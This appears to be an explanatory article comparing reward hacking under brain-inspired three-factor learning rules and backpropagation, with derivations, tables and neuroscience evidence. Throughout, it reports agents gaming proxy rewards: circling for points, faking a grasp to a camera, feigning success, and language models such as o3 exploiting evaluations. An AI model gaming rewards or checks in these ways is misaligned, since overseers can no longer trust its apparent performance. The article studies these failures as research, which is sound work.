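# Whether local three-factor learning rules change how reward misspecification shows up

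## What reward misspecification and three-factor learning are

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward signal that trains a learning system and the outcome its designer wanted. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, tries actions, receives a numerical score for the result, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored higher. These scores rarely capture everything designers care about, and agents often score highly but behave wrongly.

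Most of the well-known recent cases of reward misspecification involve neural networks that learn by backpropagation, an algorithm that calculates how each connection in the network affects the error and adjusts the connection to reduce it. Brains probably learn differently. According to one influential theory, a connection between two nerve cells changes with the activity of both cells and with a third signal, often tied to reward, that reaches many connections at once. Researchers call this a three-factor learning rule, and engineers have begun to use such rules in robots and brain-inspired hardware. It is an open question whether a wrong reward produces different failures when a three-factor rule replaces backpropagation.

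### How a reward goes wrong

The proxy reward is the signal that training uses. The true reward measures how well the agent does what the designer wanted. The agent does not receive it, and often nobody has written it down. Reward misspecification is any difference between the two rewards that can affect what the agent learns.

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, is behaviour that raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls or stays low. The standard example comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues trained an agent on the in-game score, assuming that a high score meant a well-run race. But the game also gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never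 finished the race, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells that story as one of 26 anecdotes, 16 of them new first-hand accounts, from the work of more than 100 researchers. In another, designers rewarded agents in the strategy game StarCraft II for damaging enemy units. Some of those units regrow their shields, so the agents avoided killing them, let the shields recover and damaged them again. In a 2021 contest on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters and made no progress towards the amulet at the bottom. Dharna and colleagues distinguish flaws in the reward from gaps in the environment, such as simulator bugs, but concede that the distinction is fuzzy because reward and environment together define the task.

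Newer collections deal with language models that run code and edit files. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures the extent to which such models score highly by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation, and cites a finding by the evaluation organisation METR that OpenAI's o3 model did this during testing. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) cites the Terminal Wrench dataset, which has 331 environments open to reward hacking and 3,632 recorded exploits. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) is a survey of the subject.

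An optimizer can exploit a misspecified reward without using backpropagation. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions an electronic circuit that an evolutionary algorithm designed in 2002. The circuit was supposed to generate its own oscillation, but it picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead. Artificial evolution works by variation and selection and passes no error signals backwards. It is not a three-factor rule, though, so the case is evidence about those rules only by analogy.

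Reward tampering is a special case of reward hacking in which the agent corrupts the process that generates the reward, for instance by interfering with a sensor or with the memory that stores the signal. Clear examples from ordinary training are hard to find. The closest in the collection by Dharna and colleagues is a video-game agent that sought out drug-induced hallucinations within the game to feign success. Another near example is a robotic claw that people watched through a single camera to judge whether it was holding an object. The agent learned to place the claw between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. Skalse and colleagues consider the line between tampering and other hacking imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering whenever its effects appear in the environment's state.

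Goal misgeneralization is a different kind of failure, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations after training that rewarded the intended and unintended goals equally. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. It earned positive reward for a correct sphere and negative reward for a wrong one. An expert bot that knew the order moved through the same space, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulated negative reward, although it could observe that reward. This was a failure of goals because the agent still steered skilfully around obstacles. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck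 near the top of the map, which they classed as a loss of capability.

These failures differ in whether the reward was wrong during training. In CoastRunners it was wrong, because the score went up for circling in a lagoon. With tampering, the reward formula may be correct, but the learner receives a false number. In the sphere task the reward was correct at every step, and the failure came from a second goal, following the bot, that fitted the training equally well. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls this kind of goal a "proxy goal". It is not a proxy reward, because nobody used it to train the agent.

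The check is harder to apply when training never ends, as in an animal or a robot that learns on the job. Shah and colleagues built a small grid world in which an agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. They counted all of the agent's past experience as its training. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster was always better. Once it became skilled, it cut down all the trees in most of its environments, and reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. The reward had been correct throughout, but the agent's own skill had created a new situation.

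### When a reward is hackable

Skalse and colleagues gave reward hacking its first formal definition. A policy is an agent's way of choosing actions in each situation. Write J(π) for the total reward that policy π earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

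J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

In words, some change of behaviour looks like an improvement by the proxy and is a deterioration in truth.

In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room has a true reward of 1. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen, it never ranks two outcomes in the opposite order to the true reward, so the pair is unhackable. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot earns more proxy reward by cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, true 1) than by cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true 2). Leaving terms out of a reward is harmless only if their combined value is no more than that of any single remaining term.

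When all policies are allowed, including those that choose at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank every policy alike or one of them is indifferent between all policies. For a finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues proved that other unhackable pairs always exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly, because the proof works only if the policies' visit counts, meaning how often each policy takes each action in each state, do not all lie on a single line. If they do, the same two exceptions are the only unhackable pairs. Average reward is linear in the visit counts, so along a line each reward rises steadily, falls steadily or stays flat. Two rewards that both change along the line must therefore either agree on every comparison between policies or disagree on every one.

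The definition is strict, since a single inverted pair is enough. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) instead starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy, and defines reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward below what the base policy achieves. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this version as less strict. The base policy's threshold is useful because "low" true reward otherwise has no fixed meaning. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that an early definition of goal misgeneralization formalizes goal-directedness but leaves low reward undefined.

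The definition by Skalse and colleagues is strict, but for comparing learning rules it matters more that the definition makes no assumption about the path training takes through the space of policies. It determines whether a harmful "improvement" exists, but not whether a particular learning rule will reach it.

### Three-factor learning

A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, to other neurons across connections called synapses. The weight of a connection is how strongly the sending (presynaptic) neuron affects the receiving (postsynaptic) one. Artificial neural networks use a simplified version of this arrangement, and both kinds of network learn mainly by changing the weights.

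Hebbian learning changes a weight according to the joint activity of the two neurons it connects. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018) stress in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* that the weight doesn't change when spikes arrive at a resting neuron or when an excited neuron receives no spikes. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) is a precise version of Hebbian learning in which the order of the spikes matters. In many preparations, a synapse strengthens when the presynaptic spike comes a few milliseconds before the postsynaptic one and weakens when the order is reversed.

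A Hebbian rule has no term for whether the resulting behaviour was good. *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules* (Frémaux and Gerstner, 2016) explains the problem with a rat in a T-shaped maze. At the junction, cells that represent the rat's position are active together with cells that represent "turn left". A Hebbian rule acts on the link between them whether or not there is cheese on the left. Timing is also a problem, because spikes last milliseconds while the outcome of a turn may take seconds to arrive.

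Three-factor rules deal with both difficulties in two steps. Joint activity does not change the weight directly. It leaves a temporary mark at the synapse, the eligibility trace e, which fades with a time constant τ:

de/dt = −e/τ + H(pre, post)

Here H is some measure of joint presynaptic and postsynaptic activity. The weight w moves only when a third factor M arrives while the trace is still there:

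dw/dt = M(t) · e

Suppose the left turn sets the trace to 1 and τ is one second. The trace shrinks to about 0.37 after one second and 0.05 after three, so cheese that arrives after three seconds changes the weight about a seventh as much as cheese that arrives after one. Synapses that took no part in the turn have no trace from it, so the same M does not change them. Gerstner and colleagues expect traces for learning actions to last between 200 milliseconds and 2 seconds, about the time from the start of a simple movement to its result.

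The third factor, M, controls both the speed and the direction of weight change. The weight does not change when M is zero, and a positive trace weakens the connection when M is negative. M has no index for a particular neuron in the equations because the neurons that release chemicals such as dopamine branch across large regions and reach many synapses in parallel. Theorists therefore call M a global factor, unlike the local factors "pre" and "post", although no single chemical reaches every synapse in the brain.

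In models of reward learning, M is usually the reward prediction error, which is the received reward minus the expected reward. The activity of dopamine neurons resembles this quantity. In many models, a separate part of the learner, called the critic, estimates the expected reward. *SpikeAEC*, a recent controller for mobile robots, uses a critic in this way, with a fading trace at each plastic synapse and one prediction error for the whole network. Reward-modulated STDP, or R-STDP, uses spike timing for H. M need not concern reward, however. Frémaux and Gerstner also discuss rules in which it signals surprise. *Three-Factor Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Mazurek, Caputa and colleagues, 2025) includes rules whose third factor is an error signal, some of which aim to approximate backpropagation, so there is no sharp boundary around what counts as a three-factor rule.

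Backpropagation measures the error at the network's output and uses the chain rule of calculus to pass error signals backwards through the layers. This calculates how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. For a weight in an early layer, the calculation uses the weights of all the layers after it, which a biological synapse has no evident way to obtain. In spiking networks, the usual version must also store the state of every neuron at every time step, as Mazurek and colleagues note. A synapse under a broadcast three-factor rule needs only its own trace and one shared number. Both methods address credit assignment, the problem of deciding which weights, and which past actions, should change after an outcome. In reinforcement learning, both can start from the same reward, but backpropagation assigns credit by calculating each weight's influence, while the three-factor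 rule assigns it according to which synapses were recently active.

### The question in its smallest form

A learner with one situation and two available actions is enough to make the question exact.

| Action | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Intended action | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Exploit | 1.0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the learner chooses the exploit. The learner's average proxy reward is 0.6 + 0.4p and its average true reward is 0.6 − 0.6p, so increasing p raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Because the visit counts lie on a line, the two rewards rank any two different policies in opposite orders, which makes the pair hackable in the strongest sense.

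If a three-factor learner currently picks each action half the time and its third factor, M, is the reward prediction error, its expected reward is 0.8. M is then +0.2 after the exploit and −0.2 after the intended action. In the simplest version, where a positive trace marks the connections behind the chosen action, the connections for the exploit grow stronger and those for the intended action grow weaker, although only the intended action is worth anything to the designer. The true reward appears in neither the three-factor equations nor backpropagation.

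The example is more extreme than most real tasks. Because the action with the higher proxy reward is always the worse one, the proxy does not correlate with the true reward and would not qualify as a proxy under the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. In practice, both rewards often rise at first as the agent becomes more competent. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments in which the true reward then suddenly collapsed while the proxy reward kept rising. They also note that agents often settle on behaviour that is suboptimal even under the proxy, and that better optimization can abruptly change what an agent does. Two learning rules given the same reward could therefore still produce different behaviour for as long as anyone observes them.

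So the comparison has to hold the network, the environment and the reward fixed and change only the rule that updates the weights. Four things are then worth measuring:

- whether the exploit appears, that is, whether p rises at all;
- how soon, for example how many choices the learner makes before p passes one half;
- how completely, which is the final value of p and the true reward lost, 0.6p;
- whether it lasts, both under further training and after the designer corrects the reward.

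It is hard to compare learning rules with everything else held fixed, because the rules also differ in how well they learn. *Reward-Modulated Local Learning in Spiking Encoders* (2026) notes that gradient-based training of spiking networks typically achieves higher benchmark accuracy than strictly local spike-timing rules. A three-factor learner that never finds an exploit may simply be a poor learner, in which case it would also miss the intended behaviour.

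As of December 2026, no experiment has turned up in the literature that uses a deliberately wrong reward and varies only the update rule. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* has the closest design. It compares DeepSeek-V3 with a sibling model to test whether extra reinforcement learning goes together with more hacking. The comparison varies how much the models learned from reward, but both learned by backpropagation. Work on three-factor rules has mostly tested new rules on mazes, pole balancing and pattern recognition, with rewards that the experimenters had no reason to think were wrong.

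## The learning rules compared, from broadcast reward to approximate backpropagation

A wrong reward may have different effects under different local rules, because the word "local" covers several designs. *NeuroTrain* (Caviglia, Marostica and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes locality in time from locality in space. A rule is local in time if each update needs only current activity and a small running record, such as an eligibility trace. Backpropagation through time (BPTT), the standard method for networks whose activity unfolds over many steps, is not local in time because it stores the whole episode and works backwards through it. A rule is local in space if it updates each weight using only the activity on the two sides of the connection, and possibly one global signal, without waiting for a pass through the entire network to finish.

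Rules also differ in the third factor. In the simplest rules, every connection receives the same number M, and its weight changes by M · e. Other rules give each receiving neuron i its own value M_i. Gerstner and colleagues count both as three-factor rules and point out that standard backpropagation fits the form M_i · e if M_i is a weighted sum of the errors in the next layer.

### One number for every connection

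Reward-modulated STDP (R-STDP) delivers very little information to each connection. Its equations are

de/dt = −e/τ + STDP(pre, post)

dw/dt = (R − b) · e

where R is the reward and b is a baseline, usually the average reward. These are the general three-factor equations with spike timing as the Hebbian term and R − b as the third factor. When the reward arrives, each weight changes by R − b times whatever is left of its own trace. Everything except R − b is available at the synapse.

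According to *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules*, a running average of past rewards works well as the baseline if the learner repeats a single task. If it has to learn two tasks that give different rewards, a single average fits neither task, and the learner fails to learn both. It then needs a separate average for each task.

A reward signal sent to many synapses at once can still train a single neuron. In one experiment, monkeys received food for raising the firing rate of an arbitrarily chosen neuron, and learned to do so within minutes. Legenstein, Pecevski and Maass (2008), in *A Learning Theory for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity with Application to Biofeedback*, simulated a version of this with 4,000 neurons. They sent one reward signal to all 142,813 synapses between excitatory neurons (those that make other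 neurons more likely to fire). For ten minutes of simulated time, the signal rose whenever neuron A fired and fell whenever neuron B fired, and then they swapped the two neurons' roles. A's firing rate rose and then fell, B's did the reverse, and the average rate of 20 other neurons stayed the same. Because the rewarded quantity was arbitrary, the simulation is analogous evidence that a broadcast rule can reinforce whatever raises the reward, even if the cause is a single neuron among thousands.

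R-STDP began as a heuristic. R-max, by contrast, comes from a derivation that starts with the policy gradient, the direction in weight space that most increases expected reward. Its trace records how far the neuron's activity departed from what its input would lead one to expect:

de/dt = −e/τ + H(pre, post) − ⟨H(pre, post) | pre⟩

dw/dt = M · e, with M = R or M = R − b

The angle brackets stand for the average coincidence of presynaptic and postsynaptic spikes, given the presynaptic input. The rule needs a neuron that fires partly at random, because a neuron that always fired as expected would leave no trace. The synapse also needs an estimate of how likely the neuron was to fire.

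We can compare the two rules by hand using the learner with two actions, which earns a proxy reward of 1.0 for the exploit and 0.6 for the intended action. Suppose one neuron triggers the exploit by firing and the intended action by staying silent, and that it currently fires half the time. Under R-max, the trace is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 after the exploit and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 after the intended action. As before, M is +0.2 after the exploit and −0.2 after the intended action, so both choices raise the weight by 0.1. If the firing probability is a logistic function of the weight, this is exactly the slope of the average proxy reward with respect to the weight. For a small increase in the weight, the firing probability rises by 0.25 per unit of weight and the average reward rises by 0.4 per unit of probability, which gives a slope of 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1.

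A simplified R-STDP trace, equal to 1 after a spike and 0 otherwise, raises the weight by 0.2 half the time and leaves it unchanged the other half, which also averages 0.1. The two rules agree because, with this baseline, both change the weight on average by the covariance between the reward and the Hebbian term H. The biological STDP window also has a negative part, which applies when the postsynaptic spike comes first. That part has no role in the R-max derivation, and Frémaux and Gerstner report that including it generally neither helps nor harms.

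R-max and R-STDP produce different average updates when the baseline is missing. R-max then makes updates of +0.5 and −0.3, which are more scattered than with the baseline but still average 0.1. The R-STDP average becomes 0.5, of which 0.4 is drift unrelated to which action earned more reward. *Coexistence of Reward and Unsupervised Learning During the Operant Conditioning* traces the difference to R-max's assumption that the synapse has an unbiased estimate of the neuron's momentary firing rate. Classical R-STDP can avoid the drift only if the mean of the reward signal is zero or something subtracts it.

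Rules that depend on covariance are slow, typically needing thousands of trials, because any single update may point the wrong way. A critic can speed up learning while the third factor remains a single broadcast number. Frémaux, Sprekeler and Gerstner (2013), in *Reinforcement Learning Using a Continuous Time Actor-Critic Framework with Spiking Neurons*, used the temporal-difference error, which is the reward just received plus the change in the critic's prediction of future reward. Their network learned to find a hidden platform in a simulated water maze in about as many trials as real animals need. However, the presynaptic neurons already encoded the simulated animal's position, and the rule does not explain how that code arises. Once the critic's predictions are correct, the error vanishes and learning stops. Learning should presumably start again as soon as the agent meets an exploit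 that gives more reward than predicted, but the maze did not test this.

### Evidence that synapses keep traces

All of these rules need a physical trace at the synapse that outlasts the spikes. Gerstner and colleagues reviewed four experiments that looked for such a trace by applying the third factor at varying delays after paired activity.

In the striatum, a brain region involved in choosing actions, experimenters released the transmitter glutamate onto a single synapse to imitate presynaptic spikes. They followed each release with three postsynaptic spikes, repeated this pairing ten times in a second, and used light to trigger a burst of dopamine. After 15 trials, the synapse had grown if the dopamine began during the pairings or up to one second after them. Dopamine two seconds before the pairings or four seconds after them had no effect. This implies that the synapse keeps a trace of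 the pairings that fades over about a second.

Slices of visual and frontal cortex had two traces, both longer-lasting. Pairing spikes with the presynaptic one first strengthened synapses if noradrenaline arrived within five seconds, but not after ten. Pairing them in the opposite order weakened synapses if serotonin arrived within 2.5 seconds, but not after five. The equations have one M that can be positive or negative, whereas here one chemical strengthened synapses and another weakened them.

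The other two experiments studied the hippocampus, which is important for spatial memory. One group stimulated cells for about eight minutes in a pattern that normally weakens synapses, and found that dopamine turned the weakening into strengthening if it arrived within about a minute. Because this trace lasted on the order of minutes, Gerstner and colleagues suggest that it may have more to do with storing memories long-term than with learning actions, which needs shorter traces.

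The other group stimulated input fibres for one second, too weakly to make the receiving neuron fire, and then injected current to produce a long electrical discharge called a plateau potential. The inputs strengthened even when stimulation had ended one or two seconds before the plateau, and five pairings were enough for a large effect. The experimenters thought presynaptic activity alone might set the trace. Gerstner and colleagues instead treat the slight excitation of the receiving neuron as the second factor and the plateau as the third. Since a plateau occurs in one neuron at a time, they leave open whether it reflects a broadcast signal that only some neurons respond to or an error signal meant for particular neurons.

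The striatal and plateau results fit the range of 200 milliseconds to 2 seconds that theorists expected for learning actions. The cortical traces were longer, and the dopamine effect in the hippocampus was much longer. The experiments are good evidence that synapses can store a trace until a third factor arrives, but they did not test reward hacking, because no animal was working for a reward that misrepresented a goal.

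### Learning from random perturbations

Weight perturbation does without any record of neural activity. The learner adds a small random number ξ to each weight, acts, and collects the reward R. It then changes each weight by

Δw = (η/σ²) · (R − b) · ξ

where η sets the speed of learning and σ² is the variance of ξ. If the perturbed network did better than the baseline, the weights move in the direction of the perturbation, and otherwise they move the opposite way. Each connection needs only its own ξ and the broadcast difference R − b. With small perturbations the average update follows the slope of expected reward, so in the example with two actions it is again 0.1 times η. Strictly speaking this is not a three-factor rule, because presynaptic and postsynaptic activity do not appear in it. Evolution strategies average the same kind of update over many perturbed copies of a network, and researchers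 have used them to train language models without backpropagation.

Node perturbation adds the random number to the input of a neuron instead. For the connection from neuron j to neuron i, the update is

Δw_ij = (η/σ²) · (R − b) · ξ_i · x_j

where x_j is the presynaptic activity and ξ_i is the disturbance to the receiving neuron. This does have three factors, and it is a close relative of R-max, in which the neuron's own random firing takes the place of ξ_i. If an action takes several steps, the synapse can add up the products ξ_i · x_j in an eligibility trace until the reward comes.

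Weight perturbation and node perturbation are both unbiased when the perturbations are small, but weight perturbation is noisier. In a layer of 100 neurons with 100 inputs each, it changes all 10,000 weights at random and measures their combined effect with one number, while node perturbation randomly disturbs only the 100 neurons.

### Feedback for individual neurons

A hidden neuron, one between input and output, affects behaviour only through later connections. A broadcast reward contains no information about how much a particular hidden neuron contributed. Attention-gated rules supply this information by sending a signal back from the chosen action. The early versions, AGREL and AuGMEnT, used a single hidden layer and a handful of inputs, and AuGMEnT also handles tasks that take several actions before any reward comes. Pozzi, Bohté and Roelfsema (2018), in *A Biologically Plausible Learning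 Rule for Deep Learning in the Brain*, extended the idea to several layers with a rule they called Q-AGREL:

Δw_ij = α · x_j · g_i · δ · fb_i

Here α is the learning rate, x_j is the presynaptic activity, and g_i is 1 if the receiving neuron i is active and 0 if it is silent. The network first predicts the reward for each action and usually picks the action with the highest prediction. Only the chosen output then sends a signal back through a separate set of feedback connections. This signal passes only through active neurons, and fb_i is the amount that reaches neuron i. When the reward arrives, the network broadcasts the prediction error δ, and each connection multiplies the four factors.

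Pozzi and colleagues showed that this update equals backpropagation of the error in the chosen action's predicted reward, provided the feedback weights match the forward weights. In their experiments, the two sets of weights started out identical and stayed that way because they received identical updates. A brain would need some other way to match them.

Q-AGREL learned to classify images from a reward of 1 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one. On handwritten digits, networks with convolutional layers reached 99.17 percent accuracy with Q-AGREL and 99.19 percent with backpropagation. On small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 72.70 percent with Q-AGREL and 72.25 percent with backpropagation, and with 100 classes it was 34.93 and 39.48 percent. Q-AGREL often needed more passes through the training data than backpropagation, up to about 2.5 times as many, partly because backpropagation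 used the right label for every image, while Q-AGREL used only a reward for whether the chosen label was correct.

Q-AGREL follows the gradient of a prediction error, not the policy gradient. In the example with two actions, its predictions would approach 1.0 for the exploit and 0.6 for the intended action. Because it nearly always takes the action with the higher prediction, the probability of the exploit would jump once that prediction moved ahead, whereas R-max would raise it gradually. This jump is a prediction from the equations. It would come more from choosing actions by predicted reward than from locality, so a backpropagation learner that chose the same way should show it too.

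Feedback alignment deals with the need for matching weights. Ororbia (2023), in *Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, finds little or no physiological evidence that the brain assigns credit as backpropagation does, by passing errors back through the forward weights. Feedback alignment replaces those weights with fixed random numbers. In the direct version, the network finishes its forward pass, compares its outputs with their targets, and sends the vector of output errors, err, straight to each hidden layer l:

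g_l = B_l · err

B_l is a fixed random matrix. Each weight changes in proportion to its presynaptic activity, the slope of the receiving neuron's response, and that neuron's entry in g_l. These updates differ from the gradient, especially early in training. Training works because the forward weights gradually align with the random feedback, which makes the updates point in roughly the right direction. The rule is not fully local in space, since no weight can change until the network has computed its outputs.

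Feedback alignment needs an error for every output, but a reward is only one number. For a network that outputs probabilities, the policy gradient supplies these errors. If the network chooses output k with probability p_k, the error for that output is (R − b) · (a_k − p_k), where R is the reward, b is a baseline, and a_k is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others. The feedback to the hidden neurons is computed from these errors, so its only reward information is the same R that a broadcast rule uses. Making the signal neuron-specific adds information about which neurons mattered for the choice, but not about what the designer wanted.

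Eligibility propagation, or e-prop, combines neuron-specific signals with traces. The change in a weight is

Δw_ij = −η · Σ_t L_i(t) · e_ij(t)

summed over time steps t. The trace e_ij estimates how a small change in the weight would have altered the firing of neuron i through that neuron's own internal state. The synapse can update it as the network runs, with no need to store the past. The learning signal L_i adds up the errors at the outputs, each multiplied by the weight from neuron i to that output. The rule leaves out any influence that neuron i has by way of other hidden neurons, so it only approximates the gradient. Caviglia and colleagues classify e-prop as local in time but not in space.

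*Score Broadcast and Decorrelation* (2026) derives the third factor from the loss, the quantity that training minimises, whereas neuroscientists usually assume it. The derivation covers a broad family of loss functions in supervised learning, where each training example comes with a correct answer.

Two further local schemes, predictive coding and equilibrium propagation, need no reward signal. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of a neighbouring one, and the weights change to reduce the local prediction errors. In equilibrium propagation, the network settles into a stable state, then settles again after the trainer nudges its outputs towards a target. Each weight changes according to how the joint activity of the two neurons it connects differs between the two states. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) groups equilibrium propagation with methods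 that recover the gradient exactly under certain conditions. Neither scheme provides a proxy reward to hack unless someone uses the scheme in a learner trained on reward.

### How local rules perform against backpropagation

Atwi, Roux and colleagues (2026) ran the most controlled recent comparison in *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network*. They trained a network of 512 spiking neurons to control the 12 leg joints of a full-size humanoid in simulation. The network learned by imitating an expert controller that had learned to walk by reinforcement learning. They compared R-STDP, e-prop and BPTT using the same network, training procedure and optimizer, and tuned the learning rate for each. A fourth version kept its internal connections frozen and learned only the output weights. Survival is the share of a ten-second trial that the robot completed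 before it fell.

| Training of the internal connections | Imitation error | Survival | Velocity error (m/s) | Mean firing rate (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 0.112 | 43.7% | 1.27 | 10.8 |
| R-STDP | 0.724 | 11.2% | not measurable | 158.1 |
| e-prop | 0.063 | 100% | 0.71 | 10.0 |
| BPTT | 0.065 | 98.0% | 0.73 | 10.9 |

The e-prop updates pointed in almost the same direction as the BPTT updates, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 for the internal connections (1 is a perfect match). R-STDP did worse than not training the internal connections at all. Atwi and colleagues conclude that success depends on whether each neuron gets its own feedback.

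That conclusion is plausible, but R-STDP had other disadvantages in the test. Learning from the covariance of activity and reward requires random variation in the activity, and the neuron model in the study has no noise term. The baseline was a running average of recent errors across all movements, and that kind of baseline fails when a learner faces several tasks at once. Every version received an error at each time step, so the study doesn't show how e-prop would perform with a rare or delayed reward.

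The velocity column is more relevant to reward misspecification. The commanded speeds averaged 0.77 metres per second, so a robot that stood still would have had an error of about 0.77. Both e-prop and BPTT kept the robot upright, but their velocity errors were barely lower than that. The researchers had saved whichever version of each network survived longest, which selected for staying upright. The training signal was the behaviour of an expert that followed commands well, so this isn't reward hacking. But the two rules fell short by nearly the same amount, which is weak evidence, by analogy, that close approximations to the gradient fail in similar ways. On the real robot, every run ended in a fall, after three to nine seconds with e-prop and after a few seconds with BPTT.

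Surveys describe a similar divide. Mazurek and colleagues report that e-prop came close to BPTT on tasks that included speech recognition and word prediction, and that a later rule, MDGL, which also passes error signals between neighbouring neurons, did better than e-prop. Caviglia and colleagues describe R-STDP as limited to shallow networks and simple tasks. The strongest spiking learners on complex reinforcement-learning benchmarks use backpropagation, with a smooth function replacing the spike's unusable derivative. Al Mubasher and Awad find that the largest networks of any kind still rely on backpropagation or methods closely derived from it. These comparisons are direct evidence of how well the rules learn, but none used a deliberately wrong reward, so the effect on reward hacking has to be predicted.

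### What "local" leaves open

Each property of a learning rule leads to a different prediction. A rule that is local in time may miss an exploit whose payoff comes long after the eligibility trace has faded, unless a critic provides an earlier learning signal. A scalar third factor makes learning noisier, which should delay both the exploit and the intended behaviour. Biased updates can push behaviour in a direction that neither the proxy reward nor the true reward favours. If the third factor is an imitation error, as in the humanoid study, the learner has no reward of its own to exploit, though it could copy an exploit from its teacher.

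Replacing BPTT with R-STDP would change all of these properties except the last. Switching to e-prop would remove the stored history but keep the neuron-specific errors, so it would be a much better test of locality in time alone. In the table, bias means a lasting difference between the average update and the gradient, and noise means the scatter of single updates around their average.

| Rule | Third factor | Bias | Noise |
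|---|---|---|---|
| R-STDP | Scalar | Drift unless the baseline equals the mean reward | High |
| R-max | Scalar | None if the estimate of expected firing is right | High, less with a good baseline |
| Weight perturbation | Scalar | None for small perturbations | Very high, grows with the number of weights |
| Node perturbation | Scalar | None for small perturbations | High, grows with the number of neurons |
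| AGREL, AuGMEnT | Scalar prediction error times neuron-specific feedback | In Q-AGREL, none for the chosen action's prediction error if feedback and forward weights match | Moderate, since only the chosen action provides a lesson |
| Feedback alignment | Neuron-specific | Yes, from the random feedback | Low with targets, higher with rewards |
| e-prop | Neuron-specific | Yes, from the omitted paths through other neurons | Low with targets, higher with rewards |
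| Backpropagation | Neuron-specific | None, except for the smoothed slope in spiking networks | Low with targets, higher with rewards |

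## The argument that the learning rule makes no difference

A short argument predicts that reward hacking would stay the same if a three-factor rule replaced backpropagation:

1. Whether a proxy reward is hackable depends on how the proxy and true rewards rank policies, not on how a learner finds those policies.
2. Some three-factor rules follow the policy gradient of the proxy reward on average, and so does reinforcement learning with backpropagation.
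3. Learners that follow the same gradient reach the same optima.

If all of this holds, both kinds of learner end up with the same exploits. This prediction rests mostly on proofs about learners facing a single choice, and the related experiments support it only by analogy.

### One unit that learns the exploit

In the example with two actions, the average R-max update matched the gradient of the proxy reward when the neuron fired half the time. The match is exact for any firing probability. Suppose a single random unit chooses between the exploit, with a proxy reward of 1.0, and the intended action, with 0.6. It outputs y = 1 (the exploit) with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), the sigmoid function of its weight w, and y = 0 (the intended action) otherwise. After each choice the weight changes by

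dw = η(R − b)(y − p)

where η is the learning rate, R is the reward and b is the baseline. The presynaptic input is always 1, so it drops out of the formula.

With probability p the unit picks the exploit and the update is η(1.0 − b)(1 − p). With probability 1 − p it picks the intended action and the update is η(0.6 − b)(0 − p). The average update is therefore

E[dw] = ηp(1 − p)[(1.0 − b) − (0.6 − b)] = 0.4ηp(1 − p)

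The baseline cancels out of the average update, which is exactly η times the gradient of the average proxy reward with respect to w. The average proxy reward is 0.6 + 0.4p and the slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so this gradient is 0.4p(1 − p). The true reward, 0.6(1 − p), has gradient −0.6p(1 − p), so it falls 1.5 times as steeply as the proxy reward rises.

The cancellation works for any b that does not depend on the choice the unit has just made, even if the individual updates look very different. These are the updates at p = 0.5, in units of η:

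| Baseline b | After the exploit | After the intended action | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1.0 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| 0.8 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 5 | −2.0 | +2.2 | +0.1 |

A baseline of −1 makes the unit more likely to repeat whatever it just did, while a baseline of 5 makes it less likely to.

Backpropagation gives this unit the same update as the three-factor rule after every choice, not just on average. It differentiates the logarithm of the chosen action's probability with respect to w, which gives y − p, and the learner multiplies the result by R − b. The two methods can give different updates only in a network with hidden neurons.

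### What the proof covers in larger networks

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved the general result for a class of rules that he named REINFORCE. Every unit in the network is random, and the network broadcasts one reward r to all of them. The weight from unit j to unit i changes by

Δw_ij = α_ij(r − b_ij)e_ij

where α_ij is a learning rate, b_ij is a baseline, and e_ij is the slope, with respect to the weight, of the log probability of the output that unit i actually produced. For on/off units with a sigmoid, e_ij is (y_i − p_i)x_j. This is a three-factor rule, with x_j as the presynaptic factor, y_i − p_i as the postsynaptic one and r − b_ij as the third.

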